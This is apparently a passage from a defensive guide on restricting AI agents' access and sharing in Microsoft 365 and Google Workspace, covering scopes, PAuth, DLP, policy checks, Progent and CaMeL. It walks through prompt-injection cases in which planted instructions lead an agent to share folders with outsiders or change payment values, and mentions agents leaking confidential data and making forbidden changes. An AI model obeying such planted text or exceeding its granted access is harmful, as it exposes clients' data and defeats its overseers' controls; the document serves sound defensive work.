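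The solver also found six connectors for ChatGPT and Claude that requested more access than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested access to 50 methods when 32 were enough, and it could change and delete emails although OpenAI described it as read-only. The companies may have changed these connectors since 2025, but an administrator could repeat the check on any connector.

The result depends on how the calculation penalizes each scope. In Xu's BigQuery example, a solver that counts methods would choose `bigquery`, which can write, for a task that only reads. Zhu and colleagues allow for other penalty models, so a firm could give writing a higher penalty. MiniScope also treats scopes as equivalent if they allow the same methods, even when they cover different resources, so it couldn't determine that the reporting agent needs only one folder.

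### Authorising the task itself with PAuth

Neither MiniScope nor ordinary scopes check the values in a call, so the agent could still save a report with the wrong client's figures. A narrower scope can't fix this, because the correct figures depend on what the agent reads during the run.

Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, propose a system called PAuth that authorises a particular task, including its values. They illustrate it with two banks. A user asks an agent to pay a quarter of her Citi credit card balance from her Chase account if the balance is over $1,000. PAuth then works as follows:

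1. The user signs the text of the task, so the agent can't alter it. Software called a proxy sends the text to both banks.
2. A language model at each bank translates the task into a short program in a restricted form of Python. The model sees the task and the descriptions of the available tools, but no outside content that could contain planted instructions.
3. Ordinary code turns the program into a "slice", which describes the call the bank should expect. Chase expects a transfer to the user's Citi account of a quarter of the balance Citi reports, provided that balance is over $1,000.
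4. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 in an "envelope", a signed record of the value and where it came from.
5. The agent asks Chase to transfer $300 and attaches the envelope. Chase checks Citi's signature, repeats the calculation and makes the transfer.

If a planted instruction changed the amount to $301 or named a different recipient, the call wouldn't match the slice, and Chase would ask the user whether she wanted that exact transfer.

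Sharma and colleagues built a benchmark of 100 tasks and 634 calls that a compromised agent might make, with altered values, extra tools or skipped conditions. PAuth let all 100 tasks run without user approval once the researchers rewrote the vague ones, and it stopped all 634 bad calls. With the original wording, 71 tasks ran without approval. The other 29 left out details or referred to information stored elsewhere, so the user had to approve some calls. The language model cost an average of $0.002 to $0.038 per task for each server involved.

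These results are strong, but the tasks were favourable. The researchers designed both the system and the bad calls, and no attackers tried to get around the system. Even if the 634 calls were a random sample of attacks, zero failures would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.5 per cent. PAuth "stopped" calls by asking the user, so the protection also depends on her answer. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds that slicing a task can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt may lead to a request for a broader slice than the user intended.

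PAuth would also require each platform to run a language model, read the user's full task, sign the values it returns and check other platforms' signatures. A firm that can't wait for platforms to do this could run a trusted proxy that does the checking, holds the OAuth tokens and sends ordinary API requests. But anyone who took over the proxy could use those tokens.

PAuth would only partly suit the reporting agent. The platform could check the 12 recipients and the folder because they are known in advance. But a language model writes the text of each report, and PAuth treats such text as a value that nothing can match. The project manager would probably have to approve all 12 uploads unless the reports came from a template.

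### Repeated prompts and broken tasks

The evidence partly supports the objection that narrow permissions will make agents ask for approval all the time or fail halfway through a job. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail use and found that users had to confirm between 18 and 60 per cent of requests, depending on how cautious they were. An assistant with 500 requests would therefore produce 90 to 300 prompts. People may also stop reading the prompts. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a company whose users approved 93 per cent of its coding agent's permission prompts.

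The objection is much weaker for the reporting agent. It does the same job every month with the same site, folder and tracker, so an administrator can approve its access once. If the list of operations is wrong, the agent gets an error and its owner can correct the grant. A test run on a copy of the site would catch most of these mistakes before the first real report is due.

A general assistant is harder to limit because nobody knows in advance what its users will ask for. The Model Context Protocol recommends that such an agent start with minimal scopes and request more when it needs them. Grouping related operations can also reduce how often users must confirm requests. In the Gmail simulation, a language model playing the user had to confirm a quarter as many requests with MiniScope as with a separate permission for each method. The firm could let the assistant read and draft freely within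 one site and have it ask for confirmation only before changing other people's files.

When a call fails, the agent should report which file and operation it needed, then stop. Its owner can then add access to that file or folder. If the owner usually grants Files.ReadWrite.All instead, the agent will soon be able to change everything again.

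## Controlling what an agent may share, and with whom

Microsoft Graph has no separate permission for sharing. Microsoft lists Files.ReadWrite as the least powerful delegated permission for creating a sharing link. An agent that can change a file under that permission can usually share it too, so the firm has to limit sharing by other means.

A sharing call can give outsiders access that the firm can't fully take back, and it can also remove access that other people already have. If an agent sets the optional field `retainInheritedPermissions` to false the first time it shares a file, the platform removes all existing permissions on the file, which could lock colleagues out. An agent can also set `sendInvitation` to false, in which case, according to Microsoft, the platform grants access without notifying the recipient.

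### Six ways to share content

| Form | Who can read the content | If a recipient passes it on |
|---|---|---|
| Invitation to a named person | That person, after signing in if the call requires it | The link doesn't work for anyone else if it requires sign-in |
| Share with a group | Every member, including people who join later | The link works only for other members |
| Organisation-wide link | Anyone in the tenant who has the link | It works for all 300 staff |
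| "Anyone" link | Anyone who has the link, without signing in | It works for everybody |
| Message with an attachment | Whoever receives the message | The next person gets a copy |
| Answer in a chat | Everyone in the chat | The next person gets the text |

Sharing content with a Microsoft 365 group can give people outside the tenant access without this being obvious, because the group may include guests. Anyone links are the hardest type of sharing to trace because, according to Microsoft, the organisation can't track who has access through them or who has used them.

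A link that an agent shares opens the current version of a file, so if a colleague later pastes internal notes into a shared report, the client can read them. An attachment is an emailed copy, so later edits don't reach the client, but the firm can't withdraw it and SharePoint's sharing limits don't apply to it.

Gems, which are custom versions of Google's Gemini assistant, are stored in Drive. Google warns that anyone with access to a Gem also gets access to the Google files in it.

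### When an agent's answer reveals a file

An agent can disclose a file's contents without sharing the file. The risk is greatest with an agent account, because its access builds up from many people while its answers may go to others. Suppose one of the firm's agents has an account in Teams:

1. In January, the project manager shares a spreadsheet of client fees with the account.
2. In March, a colleague adds the account to a group chat. One member is a junior consultant who can't open the spreadsheet.
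3. The consultant asks what the firm charges the seventh client.
4. The agent reads the spreadsheet with its own rights.
5. It posts the fee in the chat, where every member can see it.

The account had permission to read the spreadsheet and to post in the chat, but nothing compared the spreadsheet's permissions with the list of people in the chat. The consultant didn't need to trick the agent, and may not know that the answer was confidential. A review of the site's sharing links would find nothing wrong, because nobody created a link.

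Delegated access reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. If the project manager asks the question in the same chat, the agent can use everything she can read, and the consultant still sees the reply.

People can give an agent account information without thinking of it as sharing. According to Microsoft, adding an agent to a Teams channel gives it access to the channel's existing and future posts, files and meeting transcripts. Copying it on an email gives it the whole thread and its attachments. The agent might repeat any of this months later to people who weren't in the channel or on the email.

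### What Microsoft says about Agent 365

Agent 365 became generally available on 1 May 2026, but Microsoft announced its coverage of agents with their own credentials as a preview. The documentation for that preview is frank about the problem. Microsoft says that an agent with its own user identity might have content that not everyone in a conversation may see. Anyone who can interact with it might get answers based on its full access unless guardrails are in place. The documentation lists these protections:

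| Product | What it provides |
|---|---|
| Entra | Identities, authentication and Conditional Access |
| Purview, Microsoft's data protection product | Sensitivity labels, data-loss rules, and barriers between groups that mustn't exchange information |
| Agent 365 | Identity, policy and monitoring, but no control over an agent's internal behaviour |
| Copilot Studio | Templates with human review, label awareness and safe sharing patterns |
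| Work IQ | Guidance, and enforcement at runtime "where feasible" |
| Agents built by Microsoft | An attempt to check access at runtime |

Only the last two rows describe enforcement while the agent is composing an answer, and Microsoft qualifies both. Microsoft supplies signals such as a file's label to other makers' agents but doesn't enforce how they behave at runtime. It expects those makers to follow its guidance, and an administrator can block an agent that doesn't support the required controls.

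Microsoft's other pages are less reassuring about labels. The preview documentation names sensitivity labels as part of the foundation, but a separate FAQ lists labels and sharing permissions among Agent 365's "known limitations". The difference is probably explained by an earlier version of the sharing guidance, which said that labels protect files but not summaries and advised people to "treat agents as public collaborators". A label may stop an agent from opening a file, but it doesn't control what the agent says about files it can open.

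Microsoft (2026) announced in November that agents from Google, Salesforce, Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies would get their own Entra identities. Administrators can then see these agents and revoke their access, which is useful after a leak. But giving an agent an identity doesn't stop it from including information in an answer that some readers aren't allowed to see. Until a firm has tested whether an agent withholds such information, it should assume that everyone who can talk to the agent can learn whatever the agent can read.

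### Limits on sites, links and recipients

SharePoint has four levels of external sharing, and the tenant's level is a ceiling for every site:

- **Anyone** allows links that work without signing in.
- **New and existing guests** allows outsiders who sign in or enter a verification code.
- **Existing guests** allows only outsiders who are already in the tenant's directory.
- **Only people in your organization** turns external sharing off.

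The default sharing level is Anyone for both the tenant and OneDrive. Sites often start at a stricter level, as Microsoft's *Change the sharing settings for a site* explains. Site owners can't change the level, so an agent that only owns a site shouldn't be able to loosen it, but an agent with the SharePoint Administrator role could.

After an employee adds the 12 contacts to the directory, the firm could set the tenant and the project site to "Existing guests" and turn off external sharing on sites that no client uses. Microsoft's *Configure SharePoint Site Access and Sharing Controls for Agents* recommends similar steps for any site an agent reads, including disabling anonymous links and limiting external sharing to specific domains.

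Lowering the tenant's sharing level also cuts off outsiders quickly, typically within an hour. But links and guests regain their access if an administrator raises the level again, so someone has to remove the bad share before that happens.

The default link type is a weaker control because it applies only when nobody chooses another type. It is preselected when an employee creates a link on screen, and Graph uses it when an API call omits the link's scope, which sets who can use the link. A default of "Specific people" limits the audience if an agent omits the scope, but it doesn't prevent the agent from requesting an `anonymous` link.

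How shared access expires depends on how it was granted. An administrator can make all Anyone links expire within a set number of days, including those an agent creates. Without that policy, the links never expire unless the API call that creates them includes an expiry date. When an agent invites someone to a SharePoint file or folder, an expiry date in the call applies only to sharing links, so it can't end a permission granted directly to a person. The firm can instead set an expiry for guest access to the site.

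An administrator can also create a list of up to 5,000 domains and either allow sharing only with those domains or block sharing with them, for the whole tenant or for one site. If the allow list contained only the clients' domains, the agent couldn't invite an attacker at an unrelated company. The list is much less useful if a client's contact uses a public email service, because allowing that service's domain would let the agent share with anyone who uses it.

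Google Workspace has similar limits. Its trust rules, which Google (2021) introduced as a beta, can allow sharing, block it, or only warn the user. Google's *Create and manage trust rules for Drive sharing* describes rules that include or exclude organisational units and groups. A service account isn't one of the firm's users, so a rule for a department may not cover an agent that works for it through such an account. Google also lets a firm list trusted domains, but these must use Google Workspace, so a client on Microsoft 365 would be excluded.

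Administrators have been able to edit Google's domain allowlist through an API since August 2026, according to thenote.app's *Allowlisted Domains API*. An agent with the same access could add a domain and then share files with it. Agents that share files should therefore not be able to edit the allowlist.

### Labels and data-loss rules

A sensitivity label marks a file as, for example, "Confidential", and can also encrypt it so that only certain people can open it. Microsoft says an Agent 365 agent can use an encrypted file only if the label explicitly gives that agent the VIEW and EXTRACT rights. A label that gives access to everyone in the organisation isn't enough. The firm could therefore put such a label on salary files to let staff open them while keeping its Agent 365 agents out.

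A document that an agent writes from a confidential file, such as a summary, doesn't inherit the file's label or encryption. Microsoft's *Manage Sensitivity Labels for Agent Embedded File Content* warns that agents can become "a label-stripping mechanism". The code that uploads the agent's reports should therefore apply the label, and the firm should choose a file format that SharePoint can label.

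Data loss prevention (DLP) rules look for sensitive content, such as card numbers, and block or record attempts to send it to the wrong people. Any rules the firm already has for its staff don't automatically cover agents. According to Microsoft's *Configure agent-specific data protection controls*, policies that apply only to users and groups "silently exclude agent instances", so an administrator has to add each agent, or a security group that contains it. If a busy agent produces no events in the activity reports, no DLP policy covers it. According to Microsoft's *Map Purview capabilities to agent types*, Purview can classify data for only some types of agent, so adding other types to a policy may have no effect.

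Even a successful block can cause trouble, because the agent isn't notified of it. If a rule stopped the seventh client's report, the agent could still mark it as delivered in the tracker. Microsoft recommends sending the alerts to the agent's owner. The supported rules also cover messages between agents and people but don't mention messages between two agents, so they may miss details that the contracts agent passes to the newsletter agent.

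Scanning delays matter more with agents than with people, because an agent can upload and share a report within seconds, before DLP has finished scanning it. Microsoft's *Prevent guest access to files while DLP rules are applied* describes a setting that keeps guests out until the scan is finished. The setting applies to every site in the tenant, with no exceptions (Office 365 for IT Pros, *Using the SharePoint Online Sensitive by Default Control*, 2023). A client who opens the invitation quickly may therefore have to try again later.

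In July 2026, Microsoft added a more precise rule. It can allow only listed external domains or email addresses to open sensitive files, or block named ones, as Collab365's *Purview can block external access to SharePoint files* reports. Topedia's *Blocking external access by domain or user email for SharePoint and OneDrive* describes a test in which blocked guests couldn't open or download the file, and users couldn't override the block.

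Rules for one AI product may not apply to another. In May 2026, Microsoft tested Copilot, ChatGPT Enterprise, Gemini Enterprise and Claude Enterprise on the same labelled SharePoint file. A DLP policy stopped Copilot from processing the file, but the other three read it. Microsoft sells Copilot and had written the policy to block Copilot specifically, so the result counts less against the other three than it might seem to. But it shows that an administrator can't assume a "block AI" rule covers every assistant staff have connected. None of the four could read the file's contents when the user had no access to it.

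Microsoft's own product, Purview, has gaps too. Hoitingh (2026), in *Microsoft Purview Ignite 2026*, reported in December that it still didn't scan files that people upload or link to in Copilot prompts. Most of the newly announced controls were due to enter preview in January 2027.

### Filtering content by audience

To prevent disclosure through answers, code outside the model has to remove content before the model sees it. The rule is that the agent may use only what everyone in the conversation could read for themselves:

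```
usable content = what the agent can read
                 ∩ what participant 1 can read
                 ∩ what participant 2 can read ∩ ...
```

Suppose the project manager can open all 20,000 files that the agent account could read by June, and the junior consultant can open 10,000 of them. In a chat with both, the agent may use only those 10,000. If a client's contact who can open only one report joins, the agent may use only that report. The rule would make the agent nearly useless in that chat, so the firm should use a separate agent for conversations with clients.

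Microsoft does something similar for its Sales Development Agent. When the agent replies to a customer, software outside the model removes unrelated or sensitive deal data from the model's context. Telling a model not to reveal confidential text is less reliable, because the text is still in its context and may appear in the reply.

The filter also has to cover the agent's stored notes and earlier messages. A summary in the agent's memory has no file permissions attached, so the software must record which files the summary came from. Permissions can also be out of date. Microsoft found that when ChatGPT Enterprise and Gemini Enterprise work from synchronised copies of SharePoint files, access depends on the permissions at the last synchronisation, so someone who has since lost access to a file may still get answers from it.

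### Which controls work on API calls

A control that depends on a person reading a message on screen does nothing when an agent calls the API.

| Control in Microsoft 365 | When an agent shares through the API |
|---|---|
| Tenant and site sharing level | Applies |
| Bar on inviting new guests | Applies to application access only |
| Default link type | Applies only if the call leaves out the link's scope |
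| Expiry of Anyone links | Applies if the organisation enforces it |
| Allowed domains | Should apply, since the setting covers all sites |
| Encryption from a label | Applies when someone opens the file |
| DLP block on outside recipients | Applies when the recipient opens the file |
| Warnings at the point of sharing | No effect, because nobody sees them |

As the second row shows, an application acting as itself can share with existing guests but can't invite new ones. This limit doesn't apply to employees working on screen or to agents with delegated access, so the site's sharing level has to restrict which guests those agents can invite.

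Google presents its trust rules as limits on what users share. A firm that relies on them should confirm that they also apply to the agent's own account. In either product, the administrator can check that forbidden calls fail by trying a few in a test tenant, such as creating a public link and inviting an address on an unlisted domain.

### One report for one contact

The reporting agent may share one report with one listed contact at one client. For the seventh client, the correct call is:

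```
POST /drives/{library}/items/{client 7's September report}/invite

{"recipients": [{"email": "contact@client-07.example"}],
 "roles": ["read"],
 "requireSignIn": true,
 "sendInvitation": true}
```

A wrong email address sends the report to the wrong client. A folder's identifier in place of the report's shares everything in the folder. If `requireSignIn` is false, the recipient may be able to forward a working link. The controls handle these errors very differently:

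| Control | Wrong client's contact | Forwarded link | Whole documents folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site limited to existing guests | Allows it, because the contact is a guest | Prevents links that work without sign-in | Stops an unknown outsider, but not a client |
| Default link type | No effect on an invitation | Helps only if the agent creates a link without choosing its scope | No effect on an invitation |
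| Expiry | Ends access later | Ends access later | Ends access later |
| Allow list of client domains | Allows it | Doesn't recall a link or a copy | Stops other domains, but not a client |
| Encrypting label for each client | The contact can't open the report | A stranger can't open even a saved copy | The recipient can't open files labelled for others |
| DLP rule for each client | The contact can't open the report | An unlisted outsider can't open the file in SharePoint | Blocks only the files that match a rule |
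| Filtering before the model | Keeps other clients' figures out of the report | No effect | No effect on the sharing call |

The boundary controls are good at keeping reports from strangers, but they do little to stop a report from going to the wrong client, because all 12 contacts are legitimate guests on allowed domains. Labels or DLP rules for each client would catch that mistake, but the firm would have to maintain 12 of them and make sure each report gets the right one. Two simpler options are to have ordinary code look up each client's contact and refuse any other address, or to have a person approve each external share.

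The narrow grants from the previous section give the agent only the "read" role on the project documents, so it shouldn't be able to share them. But it can write to the Reports folder and might share that whole folder with one client, who would then see the other 11 clients' reports.

Those grants may also stop the agent from sharing anything. Microsoft lists Files.ReadWrite.All as the least privileged application permission for sending an invitation, and doesn't list the "Selected" scopes for that call. If the invitation call fails in a test tenant, the firm could move the sharing into a small separate program that holds the permission and accepts only a client number from the agent.

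Another option is for the agent to make no sharing calls. An employee could create a folder for each client and invite that client's contact to it once. New files inherit the folder's permissions, so the agent would only have to save each report in the right folder. However, the client could then open a report as soon as the agent saved it, even if its figures were wrong. Inviting the client to each report separately gives the firm a chance to check it first.

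## Checking each call before the platform carries it out

A firm that wants a dependable limit on an agent needs a policy check, in which code outside the model decides whether to allow, refuse or escalate each API call. A rule in the prompt is less dependable. The project manager could write "send each report only to that client's contact" in the reporting agent's prompt, and the agent would usually do so, but the model also reads the project documents, and an instruction planted in one of them can change how it applies the rule.

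### Why a prompt isn't a boundary

*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a careful prompt protects data. Agents worked in imitation versions of Jira and ServiceNow, two products for tracking work requests, which held some data the agents weren't supposed to see or change. Six data-handling rules in the prompt reduced the share of trials in which an answer contained an exact protected value from 27.5 to 3.7 per cent. But protected data still reached the model in 52.1 per cent of trials, compared with 55.1 per cent without the rules, and forbidden changes fell only from 8.1 to 5.5 per cent. The rules mostly affected the agents' final answers, written after they had already read the data or made the change.

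A policy check acts before the change:

1. It intercepts the call on its way to the platform.
2. It reads who is calling, the operation, the object and the values.
3. It looks up any facts the call doesn't contain, such as which client a file belongs to.
4. It applies the firm's rules and allows the call, refuses it or holds it for a person to decide.

The check has to take the caller's identity from the credential or the platform. If it used an argument that the model fills in, an agent could give another agent's name and be checked against more permissive rules.

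The decision itself takes almost no time. For *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) built a small program of this kind that took about 2.6 microseconds per decision on a laptop. They work for VotalAI, which sells a similar product. A real check takes longer because it also has to wait for its lookups and for the network.

### Where the check can stand

| Position | Calls it can see | Calls it can miss |
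|---|---|---|
| The agent's framework | All tool calls made through the framework | Requests from code the agent runs itself |
| An MCP gateway | Calls to the servers behind the gateway | Built-in tools and direct API requests |
| The platform | Every request to that platform | Requests to other platforms, or under an identity with looser rules |

Developers usually have to add this check to the agent framework themselves. Dantuluri and Sundi found no built-in authorisation of calls in three popular frameworks, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen. They tested LangGraph with forbidden calls, which it carried out, and inspected the code of the other two. The Model Context Protocol's authorisation rules give partial protection by tying each token to one server and requiring that server to validate it.

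A gateway is easier to add to a finished agent than policy software that developers install in the agent's framework, but it covers less. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) presents policy software in both forms and notes that the gateway can't protect tools built into the agent, while the framework version can.

None of these positions is enough if the agent has another token. A check in Railway's MCP server would have missed the PocketOS deletion because the request went straight to the API. A check in the API would have received the request, but could have stopped it only with a rule that covered that token. The firm should keep the platform credential inside the gateway, where the agent can't read it, and have the platform accept that credential only from the gateway's network address. An agent that bypasses the gateway would then need a different credential.

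The check also has to happen close to the moment of the change. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, describes a trading order that passes its check and then waits in a queue. If the system lowers the agent's trading limit in the meantime because of new evidence, the program that empties the queue should reject the order, even though nobody has edited a policy. Similarly, if the firm's system queues invitations overnight, it should check each recipient again before sending. Shajari tested the idea only in a simulated trading system.

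### Three rules for the reporting agent

A normal run needs 25 calls that change something: 12 new reports, 12 invitations and one edit to the tracker. A limit of 40 leaves room for some retries. The read grant from the section on narrowing access already limits what the agent can read, so these rules cover only writing and sharing:

```
For each call by the reporting agent that writes or shares:

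RULE 1: RATE
  if the agent has already made 40 such calls in the past 24 hours
      refuse

RULE 2: WRITING
  if the call creates a new file in the Reports folder
     and the filename is for a client from 01 to 12
      allow
  if the call edits only the hours and status columns of the tracker
      allow

RULE 3: SHARING
  if the item is a single report in the Reports folder
     and the role is "read" and the recipient must sign in
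     and the only recipient is that client's listed contact
      if the contact's address has changed since the last report
          escalate to the project manager
      otherwise
          allow

Anything else: refuse
```

Suppose the agent has saved all 12 reports, updated the tracker and sent six invitations. Its next call shares the seventh client's report. It then follows an instruction planted in a project document and tries to share the documents folder with an outsider.

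| | Legitimate call | Harmful call |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Reporting agent | Reporting agent |
| Operation | Share | Share |
| Object | Client 7's September report | The project documents folder |
| Values | Client 7's contact, "read", sign-in required | An outsider's address, "read", sign-in required |
| Rule 1 | Passes, as the 20th call | Passes, as the 21st call |
| Rule 2 | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
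| Rule 3 | Meets every condition | Fails on the object and the recipient |
| Decision | Allow | Refuse |

The platform never receives the second call. Rule 3 would also block a call sending the seventh client's report to the eighth client's contact, a mistake that the tenant's sharing settings would permit.

The rate limit matters most when another rule is too loose. A faulty agent making 5 writes a second would reach the daily limit of 40 calls in 8 seconds, so it could damage at most 40 files in a day if each call affected one file. The firm has to store the count outside the agent and include calls from every running copy. The counter must also process calls one at a time. Otherwise, two calls that arrive together could both be checked against a count of 39, and both would pass.

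The data the rules look up needs as much protection as the rules themselves. Rule 3 depends on the contact list, so an agent that could edit the list could approve its own recipients.

### The August 2026 test of a tool boundary

Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement, a design by Millstone and colleagues, checks both calls to the platform and the platform's replies. Before a call leaves, the software denies, defers or permits it, and it can narrow a permitted request, for instance by limiting a search to one project. When the platform replies, the software removes forbidden records and fields and masks text that looks like a password before the model sees the result.

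The rules have two levels. The person responsible for the data limits what any agent may do, and the developer of a particular agent can only tighten those limits. At the invented firm, the IT administrator could limit all agents to sharing with the 12 clients' domains. The reporting agent's developer could then restrict it to 12 addresses in those domains, but couldn't add a thirteenth client.

The test ran 71 tasks on four models from Anthropic and OpenAI, in several set-ups with three runs of each, for a total of 3,621 trials. When Millstone and colleagues added the boundary to the six-rule prompt, no protected data reached the model and no forbidden change went through. The share of trials with any security failure fell from 57.6 to 0.2 per cent. Giving each group of similar tasks equal weight, they estimate a reduction of 41.2 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 27.7 to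 54.9). In a harder set of 20 tasks, another model pressed the agent for up to 15 turns and caused a failure in 74.9 per cent of completed runs with the prompt alone and 0.9 per cent with the boundary.

Agents also finished fewer tasks with the check in place, 60.9 per cent compared with 79.1 per cent without it. Part of this drop was intended, because 12 of the 71 tasks asked for something the policy denied or deferred. The share of trials in which an agent completed permitted work without a leak or forbidden change rose from 22.0 to 58.9 per cent. But only five tasks involved calls that should have passed unchanged, too few to show how often such a check would obstruct ordinary work.

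The boundary didn't stop agents from working out hidden facts. Four answers contained a protected email address that the agent had reconstructed from a person's name and the company's usual address format. In another trial, the agent searched a hidden email field for one term after another and reported how many records matched.

The test used imitation systems. A fault in one of them affected 116 of the main trials, but excluding those trials barely changed the result. The researchers work for Redpanda Data, which runs a fuller version of the system in production. They didn't evaluate limits on repeated actions, so their results are not evidence for a rule like the firm's rate limit. They also assumed that every call passed through the boundary.

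### Rules written for each request: Progent

An administrator can write rules for the reporting agent by hand because its job hardly changes. A general assistant gets different requests all day. Progent, the system from Shi and colleagues, has a language model write the rules for each request:

1. The model reads the user's request and the list of tools, before it sees any outside content, and writes rules about tools and their arguments.
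2. Ordinary code checks every call against the rules and refuses any call that none of them allows.
3. After a tool returns a result, the model may propose new rules.
4. A solver, which is a program that tests logical statements, compares the new rules with the old. If they allow nothing extra, Progent applies them automatically. If they allow even one more call, they need approval.

For the reporting agent, Progent might first allow sharing with any address, then limit sharing to 12 addresses once the agent had read the contact list. If a planted instruction led the model to add an outsider's address, the solver would identify the change as an expansion.

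Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated banking, travel and office tasks with planted instructions. With GPT-4o, a model now well out of date, Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent. In that test, they approved every expansion of the rules automatically to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the first rules and each expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6 per cent of rule changes needed approval.

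*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that planted text in a tool's result may cause Progent to loosen its rules. The solver would detect the change, but the user could still approve it.

### Tracking where a value came from: CaMeL

CaMeL, a design whose code Google Research released in 2025, checks the origin of each value in a call, an approach called information-flow control. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. A second model reads untrusted documents and extracts values from them, but can't call tools. The software that runs the program labels each value with its source and applies rules based on those labels to allow or block each call. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that CaMeL works without changing the model itself.

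For the reporting agent, a Progent rule could require the recipient to be one of 12 addresses. A CaMeL rule could require the recipient to come from the contact list, so an address taken from a project document would fail even if it looked right.

The labels don't capture every way untrusted data can influence a program. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes how such data can determine which branch a program takes, and how CaMeL can still treat a value as trusted when it depends on an untrusted condition. Suppose the program sets a job's status in a tracker to "complete" if a document says the work is finished. The word "complete" comes from the trusted program, but whoever wrote the document decides whether it appears in the tracker.

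CaMeL's separation of the two models also isn't enough without its policy checks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports reruns in which 138 of 141 attacks of one type succeeded against one model with the checks off. With the checks on, every attack failed, but the agents completed far fewer tasks.

### What these checks cost in completed tasks

The most detailed comparison comes from the four researchers who proposed PAuth. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, offered five systems thousands of calls that 97 ordinary AgentDojo tasks didn't need, and counted how many each would allow, giving more weight to harmful ones. They call the result over-privilege leakage. They then ran the tasks with and without each system. These results are for Claude Sonnet 5 as the model that writes the rules or judges the calls:

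| System | Over-privilege leakage | Attacks it would allow | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant | 8.1% | 25 of 609 | 85.6% | 74.2% |
| CaMeL | 9.0% | 16 of 609 | 86.6% | 64.9% |
| Progent | 10.3% | 34 of 609 | 87.6% | 87.6% |
| AC4A | 11.1% | 46 of 609 | 85.6% | 50.5% |
| Claude Code's Auto mode | 30.1% | 74 of 581 | 92.4% | 89.0% |

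Permission Assistant and Auto mode use a model to judge each call, while AC4A writes an access policy once per task. A simple list of permitted tools, with no limits on their arguments, would leak 35.5 per cent and allow 99 of the 609 attacks. All five systems did better, although Auto mode only narrowly. The confidence intervals of the first four overlap, so their order in the leakage column is uncertain. Progent's leakage figure counts each call at the earliest point it could occur. Its leakage was 3.4 per cent when calls were counted throughout the task, as Progent tightens its rules.

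CaMeL lowered the task completion rate by about 22 percentage points here, while Progent did not lower it, but the gap depends on the model. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, Progent lowered the rate by 5 points and CaMeL by 4.

Other evaluations give very different figures. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that agents completed 60.8 per cent of the same 97 tasks with Progent and 29.9 per cent with CaMeL. It also reports that 3.8 per cent of attacks succeeded against Progent and none against CaMeL. In *Agent-Sentry* (2026), agents with Progent completed 93.7 per cent of tasks on one benchmark and 69.2 per cent on another. Both papers propose competing systems, and *SecureClaw* used adapted versions of Progent and CaMeL.

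CaMeL can also take a lot of compute to run. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applied it to agents that operate a computer through its screen. On 17 tasks, the models generated about 35 times as much text as they did without it.

CaMeL seems to block more attacks than Progent, but it usually causes a larger drop in the number of tasks the agent finishes. A firm can't predict that drop from a benchmark, so it should run its own tasks with and without the check. For the reporting agent, the three handwritten rules are cheaper and easier to inspect than either system.

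### Rights over things the agent creates or acquires

A policy check that allows an agent to create something doesn't determine what the agent may do with it. This matters most when the agent creates something with its own access, such as a server, a credential or another agent.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, give the example of an agent that may spend $20 on one isolated, read-only server. The payment, the order and the delivery are all correct, but the server arrives with an administrator's credential. Zhu and Wang therefore require a second decision before the agent can use what it has acquired:

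1. A broker, which is software between the agent and the provider, puts the new resource in quarantine.
2. The broker reads the provider's records to find out what the resource can actually do. If the answer is missing or unclear, the resource stays in quarantine.
3. The broker adds the resource to everything already active under the same authority, including resources acquired by the agent's helpers, and compares the total with the limits.
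4. If the total is within the limits, the agent gets a reference that works only through the broker, and never sees the credential.
5. The broker checks again each time the agent uses the resource.

The right to use a resource expires after a fixed period, or earlier if somebody revokes the grant it came from or the policy changes. A refund doesn't end the right, because a provider can return the money and leave the credential working. The limits apply to the whole group of agents, so an agent allowed one helper can't get four by registering them under four names.

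In Zhu and Wang's tests, the design accepted all 20 harmless sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. In a separate test with Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers, none of 16 unsafe attempts started an unauthorised container. The researchers wrote these cases themselves, and their proofs assume that every route passes through the broker and that the provider's records are accurate. The tests are good evidence that the design's logic is consistent, but not that the design would withstand real attackers.

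The firm could apply the same principle to simpler things:

| What the agent creates | What it may do with it | Until |
|---|---|---|
| A report | Replace it to correct an error | It shares the report, or the run ends |
| A temporary working file | Read, change and delete it | The run ends |
| An invitation to a client | Nothing further | Not applicable |
| A server or credential | Use it through a broker for the approved task | The task ends or somebody revokes it |
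| Another agent | Nothing until a person approves its identity and access | The approval expires |

The second of the three rules lets the agent create new reports but not replace them, and the first row requires an exception to it. The check would have to record the identifier of each report the agent creates and mark the report as closed when the agent shares it. SharePoint's "write" role can't impose that limit, because it doesn't distinguish a draft from a report the client has already received.

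### Wrong content in a permitted call

Suppose the project documents show 64 hours of work for the seventh client and the agent writes 46 in the report. It saves the report in the right folder under the right name, then shares it with the right contact. All three rules allow the calls, because none of them covers the number of hours.

*Ajar* includes a similar case, in which an agent had to change a monthly rent payment to 1,200. Progent, using rules written by Claude Sonnet 5, allowed the correct amount but would also have allowed 0.01. CaMeL refused both the wrong amounts and the correct one. To allow only the right value, a check must have that value or be able to calculate it.

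The firm could have ordinary code compare the hours in each report with employees' timesheets, which the agent can't change. This would catch more errors than a comparison with the tracker, because the agent also edits the tracker and might wrongly write 46 in both places.

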